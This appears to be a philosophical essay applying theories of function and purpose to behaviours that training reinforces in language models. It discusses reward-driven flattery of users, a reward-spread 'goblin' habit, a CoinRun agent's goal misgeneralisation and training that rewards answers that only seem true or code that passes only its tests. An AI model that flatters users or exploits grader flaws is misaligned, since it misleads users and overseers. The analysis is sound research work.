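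A reward can explain why a behavior is there without giving it a function. Some reinforced behavior fails condition (b). Skinner's pigeons turned in circles because food had followed their turning, but the food would have come anyway, so the turning has no function on Wright's analysis. Other behavior fails condition (a). In the small model that could answer a poem with either flattery or frank criticism, a bad score for one frank reply made flattery slightly more common before the model had flattered anyone, so the increase can't be due to any consequence of flattery.

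Condition (a) has a timing problem. The rat's press at noon can't be there because of the pellet it produces, since the pellet comes afterwards. Allen and colleagues solve this by distinguishing a type of behavior from its instances. The rat is pressing now because earlier presses brought food. In *In Defense of Proper Functions*, Ruth Garrett Millikan (1989) doubts that Wright meant this. She points out that he refused to reduce "because X does Z" to a claim about what things like X have done in the past, and complains that he never explained how a present fact could cause another present fact. Whatever Wright intended, only the historical reading makes sense for learning, because only past presses can have changed the rat.

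### Things that persist through their effects

Wright's definition also covers things that plainly have no function. In an example from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a laboratory hose springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out the scientist before he can repair it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, but nobody would say that releasing gas is the leak's function. In Mark Bedau's example, a stick floating down a stream lodges against a rock, and the backwash it creates holds it there.

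Training can produce cases like the leak. Suppose a company trains each new model to imitate the last one's outputs, without selecting among them, and some of those outputs mention goblins. The habit of mentioning goblins puts goblins into the training data, and it persists because it does so. By Wright's definition, the function of the habit would then be to put goblins into training data, which is no better than giving the leak a function.

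The usual fix is to require selection among variants, as Millikan does in her theory of *proper functions*. Roughly, a thing has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists because they did F. The full definition, in her 1984 book, also compares the ancestors with things that lacked the copied feature. Hearts that pumped well became common because they pumped better than other hearts. The leak isn't a copy of earlier leaks, and it didn't outlast any rivals by releasing more gas. In the company's unsorted data, the goblins get copied, but no more faithfully than the model's other habits. If the company kept only the outputs that scored best and the goblins had raised their scores, there would be selection, and the goblins could have a function.

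Philosophers call theories of this kind selected-effect theories. Most were written for natural selection, in which the winning variants leave more offspring, but a rat's lever presses don't have offspring in that sense. Millikan said her definition covers learned behaviors, as well as customs, words and tools. Justin Garson, a philosopher of biology, later worked out a version that suits learning better. On his account, an effect can be a function if it helped a trait be reproduced *or retained* more than rival traits. His main biological example is the developing brain, which makes more connections between neurons than it keeps. Trial-and-error learning is similar, since an animal tries various acts and keeps the ones that are rewarded.

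Counting retention as selection creates more counterexamples. Hard rocks on a beach last longer than soft ones, but hardness is not a function of a rock. Garson answers that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and one rock's survival does not affect its neighbors' chances. A language model's possible replies meet this condition unusually well, because one reply can become more probable only if others become less probable.

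Another question is how much history counts. Birds' wings descend from the fins of fish, but wings aren't for swimming. Allen and colleagues report that Peter Godfrey-Smith addresses this by counting only the effects that explain why selection has *recently* maintained a trait. Behavior analysts make a similar choice when they define a behavior's function by the reinforcer that maintains it rather than the one that established it.

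Defining a behavior's function by its most recent selection gives a better answer for released models than the clinical definition, on which a released model's flattery has no function. The flattery was last selected in training, and that remains true however long the weights stay frozen. If training selected it for pleasing raters, pleasing raters is still its function. If the developers resumed training with a reward that no longer favored flattery, and the habit survived a long period of that training, it would be a vestige, like the human appendix on the traditional view.

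### Functions without a history

Robert Cummins argued in 1975 that functions don't depend on history. His article "Functional Analysis" uses that term for explaining what a whole system can do by what its parts do, while behavior analysts use it for a kind of experiment. On his account, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the system. The heart's function is to pump because its pumping helps to explain how the body circulates oxygen, and this would be so even if hearts had appeared yesterday. He also pointed out that we would still say pigeons' wings enable flight if flying stopped helping pigeons to survive.

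Researchers who study the inside of language models often describe functions in Cummins's sense. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on questions such as what the capital of Poland is. Partway through the network, the model added a particular list of numbers to its internal activity, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same numbers while the model was processing other countries, they often got those countries' capitals, such as Beijing for China, though the step had no effect in 37 percent of cases. The function of the step is to turn a country into its capital, and the researchers could identify this function without knowing anything about the rewards in training.

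Cummins's account has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of a trait's history. Allen and colleagues describe anatomists who work on fossils and prefer this account because they can't reconstruct how selection acted on an extinct animal. People outside AI companies are in much the same position, since they usually can't see a model's training records.

But Cummins's account assigns functions too easily. Mentioning goblins contributes to a model's capacity to sound playful and also to its capacity to irritate people who want a straight answer. It has a function relative to each capacity, and only the investigator's interest picks one out. Millikan's example is clouds, which have the function of making rain in an account of how soil stays moist, though clouds aren't for anything. She concludes that Cummins explained what it is for something to *function as* a rain-maker or a pump, which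 is different from having a purpose. That seems right, and the two accounts don't really conflict. We need Cummins's kind of function to explain how a model comes to mention goblins in a response, and the historical kind to explain why it came to have the habit.

### What the history adds

A skeptic might say that the word "for" adds nothing to the history. On this view, once we know that flattering replies scored well and that the algorithm made them more probable, we learn nothing more from hearing that flattery has a function.

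According to Millikan, what a behavior is for sets a standard that it can fail to meet. A can opener that can't open cans is still a can opener, and it is defective because it is for opening cans. A diseased heart that can't pump is still supposed to pump. Something can even fail most of the time, as many mating displays do. Cummins's account has trouble with the broken can opener and the diseased heart, because on his definition a thing that can't do Z doesn't have Z as a function. Appealing to what is statistically normal doesn't help either, since it may be normal for mating displays to fail.

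Learned behavior can fail in the same way. The rat's press fails when the food dispenser is empty, although the rat moves exactly as it did before. If a boy's head banging has always brought attention from his father, it fails when his uncle ignores it. Success here doesn't depend on what is good for anyone, so the head banging succeeds when it gets attention, even though everyone would be better off if it didn't.

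John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter objected that explaining a trait's spread by its function is circular if the function is whatever effect caused the trait to spread. Skinner met a similar objection about reinforcers, and a similar answer works here. Which effect caused the trait to spread is an empirical matter, so "hearts spread because they pumped blood" could have been false. But the skeptic is right that calling pumping the heart's function adds no further cause. It gives us a way to sort later cases into successes and failures.

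Because function depends on past consequences, two physically identical things can have different functions. Millikan accepts this, and imagines a molecule-for-molecule double of you that appears by accident. Its heart would pump, but pumping would not be the heart's function, because the heart has no history. She thinks such cases matter little, since nothing so complex has ever come about by accident. In our world, the right structure is an excellent sign of the right history.

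That reply is harder to accept for trained models. One good score and one imitated example left the small model with the same weight. A developer could easily make two such models, and only one would flatter because its own earlier flattery was rewarded. Millikan would probably say that the imitator's flattery can also have a function, since the model copied human flattery, which may exist because it pleases people. That function would come from the human writers' history, not from a grader's score. In either case, we can't infer the function from the weights.

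### Selection of and selection for

Selected-effect theories face their hardest problem when several consequences always occurred together. Hearts that pumped blood also made a thumping sound, so both effects were present whenever hearts helped their owners survive.

In 1984, the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*, using the example of a toy that contains balls of several sizes and perforated shelves. When a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls fall through all the holes to the bottom, and these happen to be the only green ones. There is selection of green balls but selection for smallness, because color makes no difference to which balls fall. A large ball painted green would stay at the top. Only a property that there was selection for can give a trait its function. For the heart, that property is pumping, and thumping is a side effect.

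Jerry Fodor disagreed. In a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, he argued that the theory of natural selection can't distinguish the properties that selection favors from those that merely accompany them, and that Skinner's theory of learning had the same flaw. Roughly, his argument was that when two properties have always occurred together, saying that selection was for one of them is a claim about what would have happened if they had occurred separately. A person can care about only one of the properties, as a breeder may want tame foxes and not care about their ears. A law of nature could also favor one property over the other. But natural selection has no mind, and Fodor thought there were no laws about which traits are selected, because that depends on the circumstances. He concluded that the theory can't determine which property was selected for.

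A reinforcement history can fit more than one description of the behavior that was reinforced. For example, an experimenter gives a pigeon food for pecking a yellow triangle and nothing for pecking a blue circle. Every reinforced peck is at something both yellow and triangular, so the history doesn't determine whether she reinforced pecking at yellow things or pecking at triangles. She can show the bird a blue triangle and a yellow circle and see which one it pecks, but the result depends on what the bird is like, since another bird with the same history might choose differently.

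In 2008, Sober had replied to an earlier version of the argument. He mainly argued that "selection for" is a claim about causes, and that we can find causes without having a mind or a general law do the selecting. The toy sorts by size without either. Biologists test such claims by changing one property and leaving the other alone. If moths of the same species differ in color and antenna shape, a researcher can paint some of them and see whether birds eat fewer of those. This seems to me a good reply to the argument about natural selection. It leaves some cases unsettled, such as whether hearts are for pumping blood or for delivering oxygen, but the competing answers are usually steps in the same chain of causes, so we lose little by naming both.

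The reply helps much less with learning, where there are two questions. The first is which property of the behavior caused the reinforcement, and the experimenter can answer it by looking at the rule she used to give out food. The second is which property the pigeon's behavior now depends on, and her rule doesn't determine that. If the triangles were all yellow, she might have been rewarding pecks at triangles while the bird learned to peck at anything yellow.

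Williams borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea in which what a behavior is for differs from what the animal is disposed to do. A frog snaps its tongue at any small black thing that flies past. Frogs kept this disposition because such things were usually flies, or at least food. The task is therefore catching food, and a frog that catches a flying speck of dirt has failed, even though it did what it always does. Similarly, on a selected-effect account, the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right did so for reaching the coin, and it failed when the experimenters moved the coin. This is a reasonable description of the training, but it would have wrongly predicted where the agent would go.

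Suppose two graders score answers in training. Grader A gives 1 point to any playful answer, and grader B gives 1 point to any answer that mentions a creature. If every playful answer in training mentions a creature and no other answer does, the graders give every answer the same score. Two models that start out identical, one trained with each grader, then receive the same changes and end up identical, even though training selected for playfulness in one and for creatures in the other. Both would respond the same way to a request for a playful answer with no creatures, but knowing what training selected for would not tell us what that response would be.

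### What were the goblins for?

In practice, playfulness and goblins don't go together perfectly, and a developer can question the grader directly. This makes the goblin case more tractable than Fodor's argument suggests. There are at least four descriptions of what happened when OpenAI rewarded the Nerdy style:

- Training selected goblins for mentioning creatures, because the grader gave extra points for creature words.
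- Training selected them for playfulness. A goblin made an answer more playful, and the grader rewarded that.
- Training selected them for getting a high score.
- The goblins were a by-product. They tended to turn up in answers that scored well for other reasons.

"For getting a high score" is true of almost anything that reward strengthened, so it doesn't explain why the model mentioned goblins rather than dragons. Biologists say the heart's function is its particular contribution, pumping blood, rather than leaving more offspring, even though hearts spread because they had that effect. Likewise, the function of mentioning goblins is whatever goblins contributed that raised the score. Saying that the model itself works out what will score well and writes accordingly would be a claim about its goals, which the selection history alone doesn't support.

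A by-product of reinforcement can look like the behavior that was reinforced. Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers are playful, half of the playful answers mention goblins, and 1 percent of the other answers do. The grader gives 1 point for a playful answer and 0 for any other, whether or not the answer mentions goblins. The average score is then 0.93 for answers with goblins and 0.11 for answers without them. If training raises the share of playful answers to 80 percent and changes nothing else, the share of all answers that mention goblins rises from about 11 to about 40 percent. A developer who compared answers with and without goblins would find that those with goblins scored much higher and then became nearly four times as common.

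OpenAI's audit made a comparison of this kind, so its result fits any of the descriptions. Scoring an answer again without its goblin would narrow them down, and a second edit would separate three of them. In that edit, someone replaces the goblin with an equally whimsical image that has no creature in it, such as a very small and disappointed accountant. These are the results to expect:

| What training selected | Score after deleting the goblin | Score after swapping in a playful image with no creature |
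|---|---|---|
| Goblins, for mentioning creatures | Falls | Falls |
| Goblins, for playfulness | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Playful answers, with goblins as a by-product | Stays about the same | Stays about the same |

This check would take many answers, since a clumsy edit can spoil a joke, and the results might be mixed. The training logs can also be checked. In the invented example, half of the playful answers contained a goblin throughout training, so goblins became more common only because playful answers did. If goblins themselves had raised the score, the share of playful answers containing one should have grown. A by-product's share could drift by chance, but it should not rise consistently across runs.

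These tests show what the grader responded to, but not whether its response to goblins made the habit common. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two models from the same saved weights. One would get the original reward. For the other, the grader would score a copy of each answer with the creature words replaced. If goblins became equally common in both models, they were a by-product. If they became common only in the first, the grader's response to them was responsible. Neither result would show what the model had learned. OpenAI could test that by asking for playful answers in which a creature would be out of place, and for serious answers about topics where one might fit.

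My guess is that playfulness or a by-product is more likely than a special reward for creatures, because OpenAI designed the signal to encourage a playful personality. But graders often respond to features nobody intended, so this guess could easily be wrong.

The designers' intentions add another complication, because Millikan also recognizes *derived* proper functions, which a thing gets from whatever produced it. The Nerdy reward was meant to produce a playful mentor, so any habit it produced might have the derived function of being playful, even if the grader was responding to the word "goblin". A mention of goblins could then satisfy the grader without being playful in the way the designers wanted. Developers usually have a conflict like this in mind when they say that a model has exploited a flaw in its reward, and a selected-effect theory can describe it without assuming that the model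 intended to cheat.

The goblins also spread to ordinary conversations, which the Nerdy reward never scored. If the model produces both kinds of goblin through the same internal parts, it seems natural to treat the ordinary ones as the same habit outside its usual setting. If it produces them through different parts that happened to change together, the ordinary ones look more like a side effect. Someone would have to examine the network to find out which is the case.

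### Do language models have selected functions?

Several philosophers have applied selected-effect theories to language models, mostly to ask whether a model's internal states or outputs can be *about* anything. On Millikan's view a thing's meaning depends on its function, so to answer this they have to decide what training selects for.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, compare training to artificial selection. Just as a biological trait persists because it aids survival, a pattern of weights persists because it lowers the model's error, and they take the pattern's function to be its role in lowering that error. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a direction that reduces error, but don't think this matters, because both processes give us a sense of what counts as doing well. They may be right, but a more serious difference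 is that a training run usually has only one set of weights, with no rivals to outlast. Competing variants are easier to find in reinforcement learning, where the model samples replies and the algorithm makes some of them more probable because of how they scored, than in pretraining, which has no such replies.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) argues against the common view that predicting the next word is all a language model is for. Its main example is Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy. A thing's function can change when people start selecting it for a different use, and developers now tune models to answer questions, give advice and make jokes. A reward can likewise give a new function to something learned in pretraining, such as the word "goblin." In *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, Allen and Bekoff distinguish function from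 design. One function of a dog's paws is to scratch fleas, but they wouldn't call the paws *designed* for scratching unless selection had modified them to do it better. Similarly, a reward that only makes an existing habit more frequent may give it a function without designing it.

Whether a model's output counts as a success depends on which stage of training sets the standard. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but most people keep writing "Warsaw" for a while. A model that names Warsaw as the capital still succeeds if its task is to predict text, but fails if its task is to answer correctly. Williams thinks pretraining supports describing the task as text prediction, because the algorithm adjusts the weights according to which word actually came next, whether or not the text is true. Training on human ratings supports a description that refers to meaning, because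 people judge answers by what they mean.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it can serve by doing so. They argue that when raters score answers for honesty, the model acquires the ultimate function of making factually correct statements, so if it later makes a false one, it has failed at something it is for. They grant that it is unclear whether training involves the relevant kind of selection, but they rely on Shea's view that learning is enough to give a system functions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) is more doubtful about pretraining, where it finds it hard to identify any function directed at things in the world, and says that Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to share that doubt.

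The argument from human ratings runs into the problem of selection for, because raters can't reward an answer for being true unless they can tell that it is. Suppose a rater gets two equally convincing answers to a medical question, and one is false in a way she can't check. She will score them the same. By Sober's test, the training selected for answers that *seem true to raters*, and true answers were rewarded because they often seem true. A frog that swallows dirt goes hungry whether or not it notices the mistake, but a model loses no reward when its rater believes a falsehood.

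*Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever, 2021) describes an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that has the same weakness. Its developers train it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its credit scores match those given by human assessors. The training rewards agreement with the assessors, although a bank would say that the program's score of 550 for an applicant measures her creditworthiness. If the assessors had habitually underrated some group of people, a program that repeated their mistake would have done exactly what the training selected for.

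The claim that rewards can give a model's answers the purpose of telling the truth is strongest when the score depends on something other than a rater's opinion. For example, a developer can run a program the model wrote and see whether it works. Even then, the reward depends on which tests the developer ran. A program that sorts any list correctly gets the same score as one that sorts only the five lists in the test suite.

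## Does purpose-talk imply a goal?

Suppose a developer shows that training selected a model's flattery because it pleased raters. If she then says the model flatters people *in order to* please them, listeners may conclude that it wants to please them. "In order to", "for" and "so that" are purpose-talk, which explains a behavior by what comes after it. Philosophers and behavior analysts have argued since the 1960s about whether such phrases can describe a rat pressing a lever, and most of their arguments apply to trained models too.

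### Skinner's account of purpose

Critics often complained that Skinner's psychology had no room for purpose. *About Behaviorism* (Skinner, 1974) lists this complaint among twenty common beliefs about behaviorism that Skinner thought were wrong. He claimed that "operant behavior is essentially the field of purpose".

Skinner's account starts from a problem of timing. The effect of an act seems to explain the act, but a cause can't come after what it causes. People usually get around this by supposing that something inside the animal stands in for the effect beforehand, so that the rat presses the lever because it *expects* food or *intends* to get some. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner answered that this only postpones the question, because we still have to ask why the rat expects food. The answer is that pressing has brought food before, so he proposed to explain the pressing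 directly by those earlier presses. He thought Darwin had done the same for the eye. Before Darwin, people might have said that the purpose of a well-developed eye was to help the animal see better. Natural selection explains the eye by ancestors who saw better and left more descendants.

This solves the timing problem, but it doesn't show that the expectation does nothing. If earlier presses made the rat expect food, and the expectation makes it press, then the history and the expectation both explain the pressing. The expectation might also affect what the rat does in situations its history never included, in which case leaving it out would make predictions worse.

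Skinner thought that early experiments had encouraged talk of purpose. In a maze, a rat runs toward the food, so the goal seems visible in the layout. Pressing a lever doesn't take the rat anywhere and isn't a natural way to get food, but food still makes the rat press more often. The link between an AI's compliment and a grader's score is just as arbitrary.

He also chose his terms to avoid implying purpose. He preferred "operant" to "instrumental" because instruments are tools, and saying that an animal "uses a lever to obtain food" suggests purpose. He preferred "reinforcement" to "reward" because a reward suggests payment under some sort of contract. AI researchers still use "reward". He was more relaxed about casual speech. He pointed out that astronomers say the sun rises and can restate this if anyone objects, and he asked students of behavior to be equally ready to restate their own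 casual descriptions.

### Can the translation be done?

Skinner considered a man who says, "I am looking for my glasses." *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) reports that Skinner denied there was any current goal to take into account. He treated the remark as equivalent to a prediction that the man will stop searching once the glasses turn up, or to a report that searching like this has led him to them before. He granted that these translations seem roundabout, and explained that expressions involving goals are abbreviations.

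The second translation doesn't single out the glasses, because the man also found coins and old receipts on earlier searches. A behavior analyst could add that finding the glasses, rather than the coins or receipts, reinforced those searches. That works for a man who loses his glasses every week. But someone can also look for a key he lost an hour after borrowing it, even though he has never found that key before and has at most a history of looking for other things.

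The first translation picks out the right object, since finding a coin doesn't end the search. But it describes a condition, already in force, that will end the activity, and this looks rather like a goal. Skinner's defenders can reply that such a condition needn't involve any picture of the future. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, gives the example of a thermostat. We could say that it does what it can to keep the room close to 68 degrees, but its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and this single mechanism explains its behavior without mentioning 68 degrees as a goal. The reply is weaker for the man, who might retrace his steps, ask his wife or feel along the shelf in the dark. No single mechanism like the thermostat's covers all of these actions, but each of them might lead him to the glasses.

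### Is operant behavior goal-directed?

Two philosophers had meanwhile tried to say what makes behavior goal-directed without mentioning anything in the mind. Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behavior* (1964), held that we explain an act by a goal when we say that it happened because the goal required it. If a flooded path means that a deer can reach food only by swimming, and the deer swims for that reason, its swimming is goal-directed. Larry Wright's version is looser. On his analysis, an animal does B for the sake of G if

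(a) B tends to bring about G, and

(b) B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

This closely resembles his definition of function, but here it applies to what an agent does.

Taylor thought that behaviorists explained behavior mechanically and so couldn't account for goals. In *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism* (1976), Ringen used Taylor's own analysis to argue against this view. Behaviorists distinguish operant behavior from respondent behavior, which includes reflexes. A blink depends on what came before it, so a puff of air makes us blink whether or not blinking protects the eye. A rat's lever pressing depends on its effect, and eventually changes if the effect does. Ringen concluded that Taylor's analysis gives "fairly restricted" support to Skinner's claim about purpose.

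Porpora (1980), in *Operant Conditioning and Teleology*, replied that explanation by operant conditioning isn't teleological (an explanation in terms of ends). Conditioning explains an act by the reinforcement that followed earlier acts, since the act's own consequence comes too late to affect it. Suppose the lever in a rat's box stops working and pulling a chain now delivers the food. By Taylor's analysis, a rat whose goal is food should pull the chain, because getting food now requires it. Conditioning predicts only that the rat will keep pressing the lever for a while, and that it will pull the chain more often if it happens to pull it once and gets food.

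Behavior analysts could answer that they mostly explain rates of behavior, while Porpora's objection concerns single acts. The rat's rate of pressing over the next hour does depend on what pressing brings during that hour, so its behavior is teleological in a weak sense. This seems a fair answer for rats and for models still in training, but it doesn't help with a released model, whose weights are fixed.

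Porpora also argued that the principle of operant conditioning assumes a teleological capacity, and that anyone who admits this capacity no longer needs the principle. One way to spell this out is to start from Skinner's definition of an operant as a class of acts with the same effect. A rat that learned to press a lever with its left paw may later press it with its right paw or its nose. If food strengthened every movement that presses the lever, the rat must already have been able to group movements by what they achieve. Choosing a movement for what it achieves sounds like pursuing a goal, so conditioning would have little left to explain.

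The small model with one weight shows that this can't be true of reinforcement in general. A good score made its flattery more probable, though it could only choose between two replies and couldn't group acts by their effects. The charge has more force when an animal or a model finds a new way to produce the old effect, because something other than the strengthening of past acts must then explain the novelty. Even then, the principle is still needed, because a rat that can pursue ends must learn that this lever brings food, and its history explains why it presses the lever instead of chewing the wire.

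In 1985, Ringen's *Operant Conditioning and a Paradox of Teleology* defended the earlier claim using Wright's analysis. Porpora had complained that this analysis was ambiguous, and Ringen answered that the ambiguity let it handle counterexamples to Porpora's own analysis. To see how ambiguity could help, suppose an experimenter has secretly emptied a rat's food dispenser. Pressing won't bring food now, so a strict analysis would exclude the case, but most people would still say that the rat is pressing to get food. Wright's "tends to" is loose enough to include the case, since such presses have generally brought food.

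Ringen then conceded that the way common sense deals with such cases suggests goal-directedness is closely connected with belief and desire. We count the rat's useless press as an attempt to get food because we suppose that it wants food and thinks the lever works. If so, satisfying Wright's formula isn't enough for a goal in the ordinary sense. A model's flattery could also satisfy the formula, because flattery tends to win approval and became common in training for that reason. But this would give someone who doubted that the model wanted approval no reason to change their mind.

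### A third kind of explanation

In *Adaptation, teleology, and selection by consequences*, Ringen (1993) argued that reinforcement and natural selection are both selection processes. He held that selection is neither mechanistic nor teleological, whereas mental processes are teleological. He traced Skinner's hostility to mental causes to Francis Bacon, who wrote in the seventeenth century that final causes did the sciences more harm than good.

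Whether selection counts as teleological depends on what a teleological process is supposed to do. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, quotes Ringen's criterion that teleological principles let us predict how a system will respond to new circumstances. Selection doesn't meet this criterion because it only filters variants, so we can predict at most that it will keep a suitable variant if one turns up. For example, Ringen thought we can predict from optimality principles that snails castrated by a parasite will evolve the best response. Dennett answered that they might, or that they and the parasite might both die out.

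Calling selection "not mechanistic" is harder to accept. The update rule that changes a model's weights is arithmetic, and each step follows from the numbers before it. Ringen's term makes sense only if "mechanistic" means something narrower, such as explaining an act by the stimulus that sets it off. His contrast between selection and goals doesn't depend on this, and it helps us think about the flattering model. If flattery is only a habit that training selected, the model may well compliment a user who has said he hates compliments, because training may not have prepared it for such a user. If the model is trying to win his approval, we would expect it to try something else.

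Dennett agreed that natural selection has no foresight, but he denied that anything meets the teleological ideal perfectly. He noted that some engineers work by habit and adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, while others are highly sensitive to the reasons for and against each proposal. He found only differences of degree between natural selection and the cleverest engineer. He seems to be right, and language models probably differ by degrees as well. One might stop flattering a user who asks it to, but keep flattering a user who merely sounds embarrassed. These differences can still matter a great deal to someone who has to predict what a model will do.

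Dennett also doubted that we can always tell when a goal explains more than a list of habits. Bennett had proposed that we may attribute a goal when nothing simpler unifies the situations in which the behavior occurs. Dennett replied that one theorist's unifying concept may be another's inflated name for a collection of simple reactions. This problem is serious for trained models. A model might praise weak poems, give way in arguments and play down bad news. The aim of winning approval would unify these habits, but so would the fact that graders rewarded each of them. The two explanations differ only in what they predict for situations unlike those the graders scored.

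### Purpose words in behavior analysis

Behavior analysts have disagreed mainly about whether to speak of purpose at all. In *Teleology and teleonomy in behavior analysis*, Reese (1994) defined statements as teleological if they place the purpose after the thing they explain, and "teleonomic" if they place it before, as references to a genetic program do. He thought both terms misleading in behavior analysis, but accepted "purpose" as long as nobody treated it as a thing. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarizes research for clinicians, gives a stricter version of his advice, recommending "reinforcement history" instead of "purpose".

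Putting the purpose before the behavior avoids backward causation, but an intention also comes before the act it explains. A person who decides on Monday to flatter her boss on Friday has a purpose in advance, and so does a model with a plan. We therefore can't use Reese's distinction to tell whether what came before the behavior was a reinforcement history or a goal.

In *Teleological Properties of Operant Behavior* (2025), Lazzeri and colleagues are more willing to keep purpose words. They argue that talk of functions and goals is valuable if behavior analysts understand it in terms of selection by consequences. They draw on Wright, Millikan and Garson to show that such talk doesn't require the future to cause the present and needn't get in the way of causal explanation. They also think it marks a real difference between purposes and accidents. That difference is worth keeping. "The rat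 presses the lever to get food" is true in a way that "the pigeon turns in circles to get food" isn't, because Skinner's pigeons got their food whatever they did.

They also apply their account to new and creative behavior, using research on how reinforcement can lead to varied acts and to responses that nobody trained directly. This answers Porpora better than pointing to past acts, since they acknowledge that novelty needs explaining. The drawback is that they use "goal" for something that a history of selection can supply. On that usage, "approval is the model's goal" could be true because of the model's training, even if the model never represented approval or adjusted anything to obtain it. Most people outside the field would take the sentence to mean much more.

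Some neuroscience uses "goal" more broadly. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* distinguishes fixed reactions, such as moving toward a source of nutrients, from cases in which an animal will perform any arbitrary act to obtain something, which is then "the goal for the action". If being able to learn an arbitrary act were enough, the one-weight model would have a goal, because good scores could make it either flatter or criticize. But the review also connects such acts with a state of wanting, and we have no reason to think the one-weight model has one.

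### Purpose as a pattern over time

The American psychologist Howard Rachlin located purpose in behavior itself, viewed over longer stretches of time. His *Teleological behaviorism* distinguishes a psychology of efficient causes, which uses internal mechanisms to explain *how* an act comes about, from a psychology of final causes, which refers to outside objects and goals to explain *why*. Rachlin classed Skinner's behaviorism as an efficient-cause psychology and presented his own as a development of Skinner's. A later tribute illustrates his idea with a C sharp, whose purpose is the Beethoven symphony it belongs to. An act likewise has its purpose in the larger pattern around it.

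On Rachlin's account, a model's compliment is "for" approval if it belongs to a long pattern of winning approval. This account suits released models better than the clinical definition of function does, because the pattern can persist when nothing is reinforcing it. It also implies that we should look for a model's purposes across many conversations, and anyone with access to the model can collect thousands.

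But the same C sharp appears in many pieces of music, and the same compliment can fit many patterns of behavior. A model that compliments everyone will please most people, so it may look like a model that is trying to please them. To tell the two apart, we have to include what the model does when compliments don't work. If the pattern includes that behavior, Rachlin's purposes are close to goals as this report defines them, except that he doesn't require the agent to represent the outcome internally.

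Many psychologists do require a goal to be mentally represented. Ramnerö and Törneke cite Elliot and Fryer, who define a goal as a mental picture of a possible future event that a person or animal is committed to reaching or avoiding, and that guides its current behavior. Ramnerö and Törneke object that a goal has nothing to represent because the future doesn't exist yet. The objection is unpersuasive, because an architect's drawing represents a house before anyone builds it, and people can judge later whether the house matches.

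The objections Ramnerö and Törneke raise against their own side are stronger. Some behavior analysts treat a stated goal as a discriminative stimulus. Ramnerö and Törneke point out that a random word could serve as one too, and few people would call the resulting behavior goal-directed. Nautiyal's small model, which learned to answer "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", had a cue of this kind. People also work for things that have never happened, such as world peace. Ramnerö and Törneke try to explain such goals through verbal rules and the untrained relations between words that relational frame theory describes.

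Another objection is that we don't need goals once we know the history. Leising and Stahlman, in *Toward a Selectionist Future in Comparative Cognition*, accept mental terms as convenient labels but think progress stalls when researchers treat them, rather than the environment, as the causes of behavior. They find it suspicious that nobody observes a representation independently of the behavior it is meant to explain. This objection has some force for rats, though brain recordings weaken it. It has less force for language models, because researchers can examine the network's internal activity and change it directly, as they did with the step that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". Evidence other than a model's behavior can therefore refute a claim that the model represents approval.

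Skinner's practical worry, that mental explanations satisfy curiosity too early and stop inquiry, is easier to accept. If OpenAI had settled for "the model likes goblins", it might never have looked at the Nerdy reward. But "it was reinforced" can stop inquiry just as easily when the speaker assumes there was a reinforcement history without having seen it.

### Four readings of one sentence

"The model flatters users in order to win approval" can mean at least four things, and someone can accept one without accepting the others.

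On the most modest reading, *approval reinforced the flattery* means that approval followed flattering replies during training and that this made them more frequent. It doesn't imply that the flattery caused the approval, or that the model has any idea of it. Supporting the claim requires a record of the scores and a comparison with a model trained without them. The speaker also has to be careful about *whose* approval she means, since paid raters or another program may have scored the replies, rather than the users the model flatters today. For GPT-4o, users' thumbs-up ratings were one of the reward signals, so for that signal the claim would at least be about the right people.

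A stronger reading is that *winning approval is the selected function of the flattery*. A speaker who means this is claiming that the flattery itself contributed to the high scores and became common for that reason. High scores for flattering answers aren't enough to show this, since the compliments could be a by-product, as the goblins could. She needs the same tests that would settle what the goblins were for, beginning with scoring the answers again without their compliments. She must also accept that a compliment has failed if it irritates the rater.

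The third reading is that *the model aims at approval*. It represents approval, or something close to it, and adjusts its behavior to get it. A reward history can make this more or less likely but can't establish it. The speaker is predicting what the model will do when flattery doesn't win approval, so she needs experiments that separate pursuing an outcome from having a habit that usually produces it. Evidence about the network's internal states would also help. *For a science of layered mechanisms* draws the underlying distinction in humans between the internal goals that regulate our actions and the external functions that explain why a kind of behavior persists. For example, a person eats cake because she enjoys it, whatever benefit a taste for sugar gave her ancestors.

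Finally, the sentence can mean that *the designers intended the model to win approval by flattery*. Design documents, training instructions, reasons given in meetings, or a decision to keep the behavior after discovering it could support this claim. A developer who foresaw that thumbs-up ratings would encourage flattery didn't necessarily intend it. Dennett illustrates this kind of purpose with the part of a vending machine that detects counterfeit coins. Whether rejecting a certain coin is a mistake depends on what the machine's users want from it, which can't be determined by examining the machine alone.

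The readings are independent enough that each of these imaginary models makes a different combination of them true:

| Imaginary model | Approval reinforced its flattery | Training selected the flattery for winning approval | It aims at approval | Its designers intended this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graders liked its accurate answers, which happened to contain compliments | Yes | No | No | No |
| Graders gave higher scores because of the compliments | Yes | Yes | No | No |
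| It learned from ordinary text to play a character who works out what each person wants to hear | No | No | Yes | No |
| Its developers trained it to imitate flattering examples, hoping that customers would like them | No | No | No | Yes |

More than one reading is often true of a real model. Training on approval might well produce a model that aims at approval, and its designers might be pleased with the result, but each claim needs its own evidence.

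### What do listeners hear?

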